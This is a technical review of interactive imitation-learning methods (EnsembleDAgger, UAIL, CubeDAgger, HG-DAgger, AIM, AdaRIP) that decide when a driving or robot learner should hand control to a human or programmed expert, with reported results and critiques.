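
The computer needs the expert's action to check the discrepancy condition. Menda and colleagues note that it can skip this check when doubt is high, because high doubt alone is enough to give the expert control. But the expert must then drive, and so has to supply an action either way.

| Doubt | Discrepancy | Who acts | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
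| Above χ | Not needed | Expert | Drive |
| At most χ | Above τ | Expert | Drive |
| At most χ | At most τ | Learner | Give an action for comparison |

The full rule thus skips the comparison when doubt is high, but the expert still has to steer the whole time. Only the doubt rule on its own lets the expert rest. This hardly matters for a scripted expert in a simulator, but a human driver would have to keep turning a wheel that has no effect while the learner is in control.

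Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, measured the burden on the expert in a racing game, using a trained policy as the expert. EnsembleDAgger used 52.3 minutes of expert actions, while their own method used 27.8 because it asks only when a state looks unfamiliar and needs nothing from the expert while the learner drives. The two learners completed the lap about equally often (95.2% and 94.4% of attempts), but EnsembleDAgger handed control to the expert 2,785 times and the other method 368 times. They then ran a trial with people but left out EnsembleDAgger because participants found it unnatural to give actions for a car that was not following them.

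The number of queries, as opposed to the expert time used, varies widely by task. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, reran EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots. It made 10% as many queries as DAgger when balancing a double pendulum, 54% when pushing an object with an arm and 86% when hopping on one leg. It learned reliably, coming within 5% of the expert's score in 72 of 75 runs. Their version sets one threshold as a percentage of agreement and may not match the original discrepancy test. They argue that where several actions are equally good, the learner keeps querying the expert without benefit, even in states its training data covers well.

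### UAIL: predicting infractions in a driving simulator

*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) drops the discrepancy condition. In its method, UAIL (Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning), uncertainty alone determines who drives, although the published algorithm still records an expert action at every step.

UAIL draws 20 dropout samples for each camera image and sorts the proposed actions into bins. It then computes four quantities:

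- H, the entropy, which grows as the samples spread over more bins;
- VR, the share of samples outside the fullest bin;
- SD, the average distance of the samples from the fullest bin;
- TD, a measure of how much the distribution has changed since the previous image (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

The uncertainty score is

U = (TD · H · VR + λ · SD)²,

where λ brings the two terms to a similar size. If 18 of the 20 samples fall into one bin and two into the next, VR is 0.1 and H is about 0.33. If the samples split 8, 6, 4 and 2 over four bins, VR is 0.6 and H is about 1.28. The computer scores steering and throttle separately, gives throttle a weight of 0.6, and adds up the results over a short time window. When the sum exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over.

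Cui and colleagues chose this formula by experiment because TD, VR and H were noisy on their own. If a car is equally uncertain in two successive images, TD is zero, and the multiplication leaves only the SD term to signal the problem.

UAIL tested its combined score in CARLA, an urban traffic simulator, on a network trained with two hours of human driving in one town. The network then drove in a second town, in test cases chosen because it performed badly in them. An alarm was correct if an infraction (a collision, crossing into the opposite lane or driving onto the kerb) followed within 3, 5 or 10 time steps, or roughly one to three seconds. The combined score separated correct from false alarms better than the spread of the steering or throttle samples alone. The best threshold differed for left turns, right turns and driving straight on.

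The score depended much more on the manoeuvre than on whether the surroundings were familiar. Its median averaged 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, a rise of about 4%, and unfamiliar weather raised it by about 3%. In the training town, with familiar weather and no traffic, the median was 0.667 for driving straight through a junction and 0.868 for turning right, a difference of 30%. This is a problem for a rule that treats high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, and it explains why a single threshold suited the manoeuvres badly.

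UAIL nevertheless improved data collection. Twelve people drove the simulated car for a total of two hours under each of three conditions. In the first, the learner took control at random for 40% of the time, as in a single round of DAgger. In the second, the computer added random noise to the driver's steering. In the third, UAIL determined when the driver took over.

| Data collection | Infraction rate while collecting | Success at junctions, training town | Success at junctions, new town |
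|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| Random noise | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| UAIL | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

UAIL had the fewest infractions during collection, and its learner did best in the new town. In the training town, it did as well as random noise, which needs no estimate of uncertainty. The uncertainty score also helped select training data from old recordings. A learner trained on the most uncertain recordings succeeded at 68% of junctions in the training town, compared with 52% for a random selection of the same size and 55% for the whole collection.

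In a pilot user study, twelve participants ranked the three conditions by how easy the driving was. The differences were not statistically significant, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the conditions demanded similar effort, but with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. Participants were split on UAIL, with one group finding it easy and the other finding it hard. Cui and colleagues suggest that experience with driving or video games may explain the split, but they did not test this.

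### Familiar and dangerous

Unfamiliarity stops indicating danger when the task itself requires passing close to a hazard. A robot that puts a ring on a peg must come within millimetres of a collision every time, and a driver in a narrow lane between barriers has no safer path. Every recording includes the narrow passage, so the networks are well trained on it and their predictions agree. Doubt is therefore low even though a small error there does damage. Menda and colleagues call such places bottlenecks and say their assumption does not cover them.

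Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, tested this with the doubt rule alone. In their simulation, a disc half a centimetre across had to pass through two gaps, 3 and 1.5 centimetres wide. The doubt rule asked for help when the disc strayed from the demonstrated path but not in the gaps, where the disc collided. During training, 73% of its runs succeeded, compared with 52% for DAgger, which leaves the timing to chance. ThriftyDAgger, which adds a separate estimate of risk, reached 78%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger needs both of its estimates to be accurate.

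The failures were worse on a real robot arm. Four people with robotics experience trained it to reach a shaft between obstacles and to put a ring on a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. The doubt rule succeeded in about 40% of training runs on each task, even though its threshold was low enough to flag half of the training states. Oh and Matsubara's method succeeded in every run with fewer takeovers. The doubt rule therefore triggered enough requests, but in the wrong places, such as the varied starting positions, where the arm had plenty of room.

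Their remedy uses the fact that people slow down when they need to be precise. A second network learns the demonstrator's speed in each state, and the robot computes

risk = doubt / expected speed.

With a doubt of 0.002, the risk is 0.02 where the demonstrator moves at a speed of 0.10, and 0.10 where the speed falls to 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would bring in the expert only at the slower place. In the simulation, the method raised success during training to 89%, and a version that also considers how much the speed varies raised it to 96%. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that the method fails if the demonstrator hurries through narrow places. In driving, speed can also mislead because people slow down for red lights and pass lorries on a motorway at full speed. Risk is still proportional to doubt, so if all the networks make the same mistake, the risk stays near zero however slowly the expert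 would go.

The opposite error, querying the expert unnecessarily, is less serious because it wastes the expert's time but causes no damage. For example, doubt may be high in an empty car park that appears in no recording, although almost any steering would be safe there.

### CubeDAgger and systems that cannot pause

EnsembleDAgger carries out either the learner's action or the expert's, so the command can jump when control changes hands. A slow robot arm tolerates this, but a walking robot may lose its balance, especially if the person reacts late. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger for such systems.

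CubeDAgger trains the ensemble so that its spread suits the doubt threshold, which saves an engineer from having to tune the threshold to the ensemble. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes every network's distance from the expert's action below the threshold on the recorded states, while preventing all of them from matching the expert exactly. A spread above the threshold is then more likely to mean that the state is new.

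The second change replaces switching with a compromise. For each motor, the robot carries out the command c that minimises

Σ wₖ |aₖ − c|^p,

where the aₖ are the proposals of all the networks and of the expert, and the wₖ are their weights. With p close to 1 the result is the median, with p = 2 the mean, and with very large p the midpoint between the two extremes. CubeDAgger sets p according to how the proposals are distributed. At the cones, with an expert steering −0.30 and equal weights, these three answers are 0.025, 0.017 and 0.05. All of them point almost straight ahead, which nobody wants. The expert's weight therefore increases with its distance from the networks' proposals. Even so, a compromise between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can be worse than either, so the assumption that the expert has one main action matters even more here than in EnsembleDAgger.

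The third change adds noise to the learner's actions so that the robot visits more varied states. The noise changes slowly, because a shaking robot is hard for a person to steer.

Kobayashi compared the methods on three simulated robots with 21 random seeds each. EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy threshold produced robust learners, but its scores dropped sharply during training. With a strict threshold, its scores stayed high, but the learners coped worse with disturbances. CubeDAgger's learners were at least as robust as those trained with the loose threshold, and its scores during training rarely fell below the expert's worst score.

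He then had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner kept control early in each episode and made mistakes. The operator could regain control by exaggerating commands to trigger the discrepancy rule, but the robot then carried out those commands and hit the walls. With CubeDAgger, 30 minutes of teaching produced learners that scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 test runs. EnsembleDAgger had only one trial, which Kobayashi cut short because of the strain on the operator, so the real-robot comparison rests on little data. CubeDAgger also doesn't save the expert's time, since the compromise needs an expert action at every step of training.

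*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-threshold rule to networks with memory that learn after every time step instead of after every round. Doubt and discrepancy each get a separate, lower threshold for returning control, much as discrepancy does in LazyDAgger. When no expert is available, the combined action of the more confident networks becomes the training label for the rest. Each network sees a different random selection of the sensors, so a broken sensor affects only some of them. In simulation, such ensembles recovered most of their performance after a sensor shift, while ensembles whose members saw every sensor did not. The method works because some of the networks still have the information they need. At the cones, none of them has it, so an expert has to provide the label.

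## HG-DAgger and AIM: learning when to ask from human takeovers

EnsembleDAgger leaves the engineer to choose the doubt threshold. A person watching the learner drive makes a similar judgement without a number, taking the wheel when the car seems to be heading for trouble. In *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for human-gated), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used such takeovers to train the learner and calculate a threshold. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) went further with AIM, which trains a function to predict when the expert would take over.

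### Labelling without control

Drivers give poor labels under DAgger because the learner mostly controls the car. A weighted coin toss at each time step can give the driver control some of the time, but Kelly and colleagues argue that the driver then experiences a lag in the controls. People adapt to lag by steering differently, and they often overcorrect, as pilots do when an automatic system alters their inputs. The learner may then train on a style of driving that the person would never use in an ordinary car.

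*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured the problem with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For one learner, the student then gave 40 more with the controller. For another, the student watched 40 of its attempts at half speed and marked with a mouse what the arm should have done. Learners trained only on controller demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained partly on the marked videos.

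Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own controller movements with the mouse. The mouse and controller movements had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, so the labels often didn't match what the students would have done. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap in success, because the learner's failed attempts also led the arm into positions that required complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn. HG-DAgger collects recoveries too, so it can remove only the part of the gap that comes from labelling.

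### HG-DAgger's loop and threshold

HG-DAgger gives the person full control for as long as a takeover lasts.

1. The person drives, and training fits an ensemble to the recordings.
2. The learner drives while the person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, they take control and keep it until the car is safe again.
4. The computer stores the person's actions during the takeover. It also logs the learner's doubt at the moment the takeover began.
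5. After several drives, training fits a new ensemble to all the data collected so far.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat. The learner here controls both steering and speed, so Kelly and colleagues combine the two variances into one doubt value, the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, variances of 0.003 and 0.004 give a doubt of 0.005.

The threshold χ is the mean of the last quarter of the logged doubts. Suppose the person takes over eight times, at doubts of 0.090, 0.070, 0.060, 0.050, 0.040, 0.030, 0.022 and 0.018. The last quarter is the final two values, so χ is 0.020, whereas the mean of all eight is 0.0475. Kelly and colleagues use only the late takeovers because by then the learner resembles the finished one.

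Because the threshold is a mean, some of the takeovers it averages can fall below it, and a car that used it to trigger requests would not ask for help at those moments. In the example, the person took over at a doubt of 0.018, where a car that asked only above 0.020 would have kept driving. The log also contains no doubt values from moments when the person was content to let the learner drive, so the calculation cannot balance missed dangers against needless requests.

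Mistakes shared by all the networks distort the threshold further. Suppose the human last took over because every network followed the old white line, with a doubt of 0.0002 instead of 0.018. The threshold would fall to about 0.011, so the car would ask for help more often on other roads but still not at the white line.

### Weaving between parked cars

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The learner had to weave between them without leaving the road. Its inputs were a few measurements, such as its speed and the distance to the next car in each lane, rather than a camera image. All the methods started from the same 10,000 expert labels and then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

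In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. DAgger's learner became erratic in the later rounds, when the human had control less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse, but they did not measure label quality.

They also trained and tested learners on a real car, an MG-GS. The parked cars were simulated, and a safety driver sat in the vehicle throughout. A second person, who could see the simulated road, had a separate steering wheel and pedals. This person started a takeover by turning the wheel and ended it by pressing a button.

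| Test | Collisions per km | Road departures per km |
|---|---|---|
| Real car, cloning | 0.97 | 5.84 |
| Real car, DAgger | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Real car, HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation, HG-DAgger, starting doubt at most χ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Simulation, HG-DAgger, starting doubt above χ | 7.53 | 12.09 |

The real-car collision rates come from very little driving. Cloning and DAgger each had one collision in about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's car drove as far, its record of no collisions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat these results only as a reason for further tests. HG-DAgger's steering was about 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs.

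To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the finished learner in many positions and compared those with doubt below χ to those with doubt above it (last two rows). Above the threshold, collisions were 12 times and road departures 20 times as frequent. However, the starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the centre line, and each lane was 3 metres wide. Some of the difference may therefore come from cars that started at or beyond the edge of the road, which a simple measure of position would also have flagged.

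A further test used maps of the road around the car, with 40 random arrangements of parked cars. The computer marked each point as safe or unsafe according to the doubt there, then compared the marks with the free and occupied space. The learned threshold came close to the best possible one.

Kelly and colleagues used χ only to assess the finished learner, not to trigger queries. They suggest that a car could later use χ to hand control to a more cautious controller. The experiments show that doubt can separate good starting positions from bad ones, but they don't show that it rises early enough during a drive for someone to help.

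### Constant watching and exclusive control

Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever people cannot spot danger and react quickly. If the machine could ask for help, people could watch it somewhat less closely. In the user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people found it hard to divide their attention between supervising a robot and classifying objects. They mostly noticed trouble when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. Alerts helped most when people were busy with the classification task.

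Giving the person full control during a takeover may not produce the best training data either. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's action with the learner's, and gives the person more weight when the two disagree, when the learner is uncertain or when the person pushes harder on the controls. After five rounds on two real robot-arm tasks, learners trained this way succeeded in 70% and 50% of attempts, compared with 40% and 15% for HG-DAgger. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, and two of the researchers gave the corrections.

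With 14 novices as teachers, the blended method did better in three of four comparisons, but both methods gained less. On one task, HG-DAgger's novice corrections reduced the learner's success rate to zero. Kelly and colleagues may be right that choosing at random who has control at each step degrades the labels, even if sharing control more smoothly works better than not sharing it.

### Confidence-Based Autonomy

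A learner can also make requests while a person remains free to correct it. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, had already combined the two. Their learner asks for help in either of two situations:

- The current state is unfamiliar: its distance from the nearest recorded state is at least three times the average distance between neighbouring recorded states.
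- The choice of action is unclear: the learner's confidence is no higher than the average confidence of its earlier mistakes of the same kind.

The teacher can also correct an action after the learner has chosen it, which shows the learner what it should have done in the state where it made the mistake.

In the test, the learner's car drove along a simulated motorway at a constant 60 miles per hour among slower traffic. The car could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Every method began with the same 300 demonstrations, which the totals below include.

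| Who chose the further demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, by anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, by requests | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, by corrections | 547 | 0% |
| Both, by requests and corrections | 703 | 0% |

Corrections alone needed fewer demonstrations than corrections combined with requests, but the learner had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 under the combined method. In the combined method, requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, mostly early in training, when almost everything was unfamiliar to the learner. Corrections supplied 73% of the last hundred demonstrations, when the learner was confident but still occasionally touched another car.

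One of the two researchers was the only teacher, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other people. Kelly and colleagues object that the learner's requests bring back the switching that disturbs human drivers. Chernova and Veloso avoided much of this problem by pausing the simulator during each request, which is impossible in traffic. Kelly and colleagues also call the distance threshold ad hoc. The confidence threshold is closer to their own, since it is an average of the signal over known errors.

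### How AIM learns the takeover decision

In AIM, the learner still requests help, but the expert does not have to watch constantly. The expert watches only the first one or two drives and takes over as in HG-DAgger. AIM uses this data to train a function Q(s, a) that estimates how likely the expert is to take over if the learner chooses action a in state s.

The training labels come from states in which the expert has acted. AIM pushes Q towards −1 for the expert's action a\*, and towards +1 for the learner's current action a if the two differ too much:

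loss = average of (Q(s, a\*) + 1)² + average of f · (Q(s, a) − 1)².

Here f is 1 if the squared discrepancy ‖a − a\*‖² exceeds a limit ε and 0 otherwise. AIM sets ε to the average squared discrepancy over the stored expert data. When all five networks follow the old white line at the cones, the squared discrepancy is about 0.17. With a limit of 0.01, AIM therefore trains Q towards +1 for the learner's steering there, even though the networks agree. Until the expert has driven through the cones at least once, Q has no label for them and depends on what it learned elsewhere.

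A second term spreads these values backwards in time, including to states in which the expert has never acted. It uses temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning that adjusts the value of one step towards the value of the next. AIM adds the squared difference

(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²,

where s′ is the next state, γ is 0.99 and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. If this maximum is 1 just before an expected takeover, the step before it moves towards 0.99, and a step ten steps earlier towards about 0.90. The function can therefore rise before the learner reaches the point where it goes wrong. Taking the maximum makes the warning pessimistic, because it assumes that the learner will next choose the action most likely to provoke a takeover.

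The learner asks for help when Q exceeds a threshold, which AIM sets so that 5% of the states in the learner's stored drives lie above it. The expert then drives until the squared discrepancy falls to ε or below. Cai and colleagues expect requests to become rarer as the learner improves, since fewer of its actions are labeled +1. But if all the Q values fell by the same amount, the threshold would fall too, and the same states would still trigger requests. Any decline in requests must have another cause, such as shorter takeovers or a learner that no longer reaches the difficult states in its stored drives.

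### Two failures of ensemble variance

Cai and colleagues illustrate their criticism of variance with two examples from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road layouts and traffic. In the first, the car in front of an inexperienced learner suddenly turns right. The expert would intervene, but the ensemble's variance stays below the threshold. In the second, a more experienced learner is handling a curve well, yet the variance exceeds the threshold and triggers a request. Because the variance was higher on the harmless curve than at the dangerous turn, no single threshold could have triggered a request at the turn without also triggering one on the curve.

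Two selected moments cannot show how often this happens, but a small test on a road with traffic cones and one roadblock gives a fuller picture. After 2,000 training steps, AIM asked for help only near these obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger, which combines ensemble variance with an estimate of risk, asked along almost the whole straight. After 4,000 steps, AIM had stopped asking, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near the cones and the roadblock. The cones were part of the training road, so the test does not show whether AIM would ask when it first encountered cones.

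### Results in MetaDrive and MiniGrid

In the main comparison, each method had at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. In MetaDrive, the learner trained on 50 road layouts and had to reach its destination on 50 others. In MiniGrid, it had to find its way through a grid of rooms and open the doors between them.

| Method | MetaDrive: steps by expert | MetaDrive: success | MiniGrid: steps by expert | MiniGrid: success |
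|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | – | 84% | – | 78% |
| Cloning | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |

The figures average five training runs, and Cai and colleagues used the best version of the learner from each run. AIM nearly matched the expert in MetaDrive. In MiniGrid it did better than the other learners, using a fifth as many expert steps as ThriftyDAgger. Temporal-difference learning accounts for much of the result. Without it, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

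The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how the expert's attention is counted. HG-DAgger's expert watches every step, so its budget ran out after 2,000 steps of driving, whereas AIM ran for 7,700 steps, with the learner driving for most of them. Counting this way is reasonable if an expert who has not been watching can take over at once, as a program can, but a person first has to understand the scene.

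Cai and colleagues state that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency, which their project page describes as a 40% cut in takeover cost. They do not explain how they calculated the figure. In MetaDrive, AIM's success rate was about 41% higher in relative terms, but it used only 5% fewer expert steps and 19% fewer steps overall. In MiniGrid, it used 80% fewer expert steps. The 40% is therefore much closer to the gain in MetaDrive success than to either reduction in expert steps.

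### A trained policy in place of a person

The expert in these experiments was a policy trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. During the first two drives, it took over whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than the limit. AIM uses the same rule to decide which learner actions to label +1. The "human" decision AIM learned to imitate was therefore a discrepancy test, much like the one SafeDAgger's classifier predicts. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people.

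People use other rules to decide when to intervene. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, and found that they tended to intervene when the robot stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's value. AIM would treat the person's action as right in every correction, and would label the robot's action as wrong whenever the two differed enough. Trained on these labels, the function could learn to request help in situations where the robot was already acting better than the person.

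*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, trained several methods in MetaDrive, once with a trained policy as the expert and once with five students who held driving licences. The students drove better than the policy, succeeding in 95% of runs compared with 83%, but most of the learners they taught did worse. EnsembleDAgger's success rate fell from 41% to 36% and ThriftyDAgger's from 49% to 45%, though differences this small could be chance. The success rate of PVP, a human-gated method, fell from 56% to 46%, even though the students drove for 49% of the steps, compared with 25% for the policy. The study did not include AIM.

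## AdaRIP: planning cautiously first, then asking the driver

When the networks disagree at the cones, EnsembleDAgger gives control to the expert. This may be premature, because networks that disagree about the best way through may still agree that another way is acceptable. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces a planner that searches for such a way first. The planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), compares the scores that several models give to each possible plan. If the models disagree even about the chosen plan, the adaptive version, AdaRIP, asks the driver what to do and then trains on the answer.

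### Scoring whole plans

Most of the learners described so far take in a situation and return an action. RIP's models take in a situation and a plan, and return a score for how likely the expert would be to drive that plan. A plan y is a list of positions s₁, …, s_T that the car would reach at successive moments, so it fixes the car's speed as well as its path. For each position, model k predicts a normal distribution from the scene x and the plan's earlier positions. The score adds up the logarithms of the T probability densities:

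log qₖ(y | x) = log pₖ(s₁ | x) + log pₖ(s₂ | s₁, x) + … + log pₖ(s_T | s₁, …, s_T₋₁, x).

A higher score means that the plan looks more like the expert's driving. The score does not measure the chance of a collision.

Scoring plans also helps where an expert could pass an obstacle on either side. Networks that return a single action can disagree there. Models that predict a path one position at a time can all give both routes a high score, because a first position on the left makes further positions on the left likely.

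*Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) had already used this kind of planner with a single model, DIM, trained on 25 hours of simulated driving. DIM adds a bonus to each plan's score for ending near the navigation system's goal, and searches for the plan with the highest total. Because DIM is only one model, its scores can't be compared with another model's when the scene is unfamiliar. RIP trains K models, each from different starting weights and on a different random resample of the demonstrations. RIP assumes access to the car's exact position, and a separate controller sets the steering, throttle and brake to follow the plan.

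### The worst case and the average

RIP has two main rules for combining the scores. Worst-case planning (RIP-WCM) judges each plan by its lowest score from any model and chooses the plan for which this is highest. Model averaging (RIP-MA) chooses the plan with the highest average score:

RIP-WCM: maximise over y the minimum over k of log qₖ(y | x)

RIP-MA: maximise over y the average over k of log qₖ(y | x)

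Suppose plan A follows the old white line at the cones, plan B cuts across it early, and plan C slows down and crosses it later. All three plans end equally close to the goal, and three models score them as follows.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −12 | −12 | −5 | 24.7 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | 12.7 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4.33 | 0.22 |

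A scores highest under model 1, and B scores highest under models 2 and 3. Worst-case planning chooses C, which doesn't score highest under any model, because its lowest score is better than any other option's. Averaging chooses B, because its average of −4 is slightly better than the next best, −4.33.

AdaRIP then looks at the variance of the chosen plan's scores. With a threshold of 1, the worst-case planner drives on because the variance for C is 0.22, while the averaging planner asks for help because the variance for B is 12.7. Everything else is the same in both cases, so the planning rule alone changes whether the car asks. An engineer who switches rules therefore has to set the threshold again. Worst-case planning will usually lead to fewer queries, and so fewer demonstrations to learn from, since a plan with widely spread scores tends to have a bad lowest score.

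Averaging is more cautious than it sounds, because the planner averages the logarithms of the likelihoods. If it averaged the likelihoods themselves, A and B would tie at about 0.168 and C would get 0.014. The −12 from model 3 would hardly count against A, since a likelihood cannot fall below zero. When the planner averages logarithms, that one bad score puts A last.

Like other ensemble methods, RIP fails when all the models make the same mistake, such as following the old white line. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that members of an ensemble pick up different misleading patterns, which partly cancel out when the models are combined. This is only a tendency, and it did not hold for the near-identical graph networks.

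The variance also doesn't depend on how low the scores are. If the three models gave plan C scores of −20, −20 and −21, its variance would still be 0.22. The car would then carry out a plan that every model scores as very unlike the expert's driving, as long as the other plans scored even worse.

### Asking for a plan and updating the models

AdaRIP repeats the following steps throughout the drive.

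1. The computer searches for the plan with the best worst-case or average score, including the bonus for ending near the goal.
2. It calculates the variance of that plan's scores across the models. The bonus is the same for every model, so it can change which plan wins but not the variance of a given plan.
3. If the variance is at most τ, the car follows the plan.
4. If the variance is above τ, the expert supplies a plan and the car follows that instead.
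5. After a query, the computer stores the scene with the expert's plan and updates the models straight away.

DAgger and its successors usually retrain between drives, but AdaRIP updates during the drive, so an expert's answer at the first row of cones could help at the next. Filos and colleagues don't specify an update method and say any technique for learning from a few examples would fit.

The search in step 1 also takes time because it starts from a rough plan and repeatedly adjusts the positions to raise the score. Filos and colleagues made it 20 times faster by choosing from 64 typical plans taken from the demonstrations instead. This shortcut performed as well as the full search on familiar roads but noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes, presumably because a new road shape can require a path unlike any of the 64.

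### CARNOVEL

Existing driving benchmarks mostly tested learners on the kinds of road they had trained on. For example, DIM and the method Learning by Cheating succeeded in almost every run when they trained in one CARLA town and drove in a second. Filos and colleagues therefore built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA tests with features missing from the training town, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles. Each method trained in a single town on demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot, then drove 27 new routes ten times each. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

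| Method | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with navigation commands | 66% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| DIM (one model) | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, best case | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| RIP-MA (average) | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP-WCM (worst case) | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

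The best-case version judges each plan by its highest score, so a plan can win even if only one model scores it highly. This version did no better than DIM overall, so using an ensemble was not enough by itself. The gain came from rules that count a bad score from any model heavily against a plan, as both the worst case and the average of logarithms do.

The choice between those two rules hardly affected success. Across all four groups, averaging succeeded in 188 of 270 runs and worst-case planning in 186. The rules could still differ in how often they trigger a request for help, as in the example with three plans, but Filos and colleagues did not report the number of queries for each.

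RIP had a higher success rate, but it didn't clearly commit fewer infractions per kilometre. On unusual turns, averaging had more infractions per kilometre than DIM, though the uncertainty in these figures was often nearly as large as the figures. On roundabouts, even the best method failed in 29 of 50 runs. Cautious planning helps most when at least one of the plans that the models rate as plausible is right, and on a roundabout there may be no such plan.

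Filos and colleagues also tested RIP on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. On scenes from Boston, worst-case planning came about 10% closer to the recorded path than DIM. The organisers had already fixed the training and test scenes, so this test may not have involved any distribution shift. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) later tested a new planner on CARNOVEL, with RIP and DIM as baselines.

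### Warning before a crash

AdaRIP also needs the variance to rise before an accident. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes in which the car crashed, and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash, an interval based on research into drivers' reaction times. That is four times as long as the warning Zhang and Cho tried with SafeDAgger, and a car at 50 miles per hour travels about 90 metres in that time.

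RIP's variance gave a useful warning of crashes, but DIM's signal, based on how low a likelihood its single model assigned to the plan, could not detect them. This supports using disagreement between models instead of one model's score. The comparison is not exact, because each signal was tested on crashes by its own method, and a better planner may crash in different kinds of scene.

The engineer uses a similar analysis to choose the threshold τ on validation data, so that the car misses no more than an accepted share of dangerous situations. This limits missed warnings but not unnecessary queries. The limit also holds only for situations like those in the validation data, while the method is intended for roads that no recording contains.

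### Learning from the answers

Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP's updates only on the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst. The success rate rose with the number of online demonstrations. They did not compare these demonstrations with the same number collected at random moments, so the test shows that more demonstrations help, but it does not show that using the variance to choose when to ask gives the best times.

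The expert was again a program, the CARLA autopilot, but step 4 of AdaRIP would require a person to plan the next few seconds of a drive on demand.

Filos and colleagues name two problems they did not try to solve. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples damages what a network learned earlier. For example, a car that has just learned to cross the white line at the cones might start crossing it on ordinary roads. The other is sample inefficiency. The models need many demonstrations to improve, so the car may have to ask the driver repeatedly about similar situations. Both problems matter more for AdaRIP than for DAgger, which retrains on the whole dataset and lets the engineer test the result before the next drive.

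### Unfamiliar scenes and likely failures

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports only parts of this approach. The least favourable result is in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), which tested whether RIP could distinguish unfamiliar traffic scenes from familiar ones. It used Shifts, a dataset of real traffic recordings whose test scenes include two cities and several kinds of weather missing from the training data. The four versions of RIP had a ROC-AUC between 50.9% and 52.8%, barely better than guessing, and versions with five models did no better than those with one.

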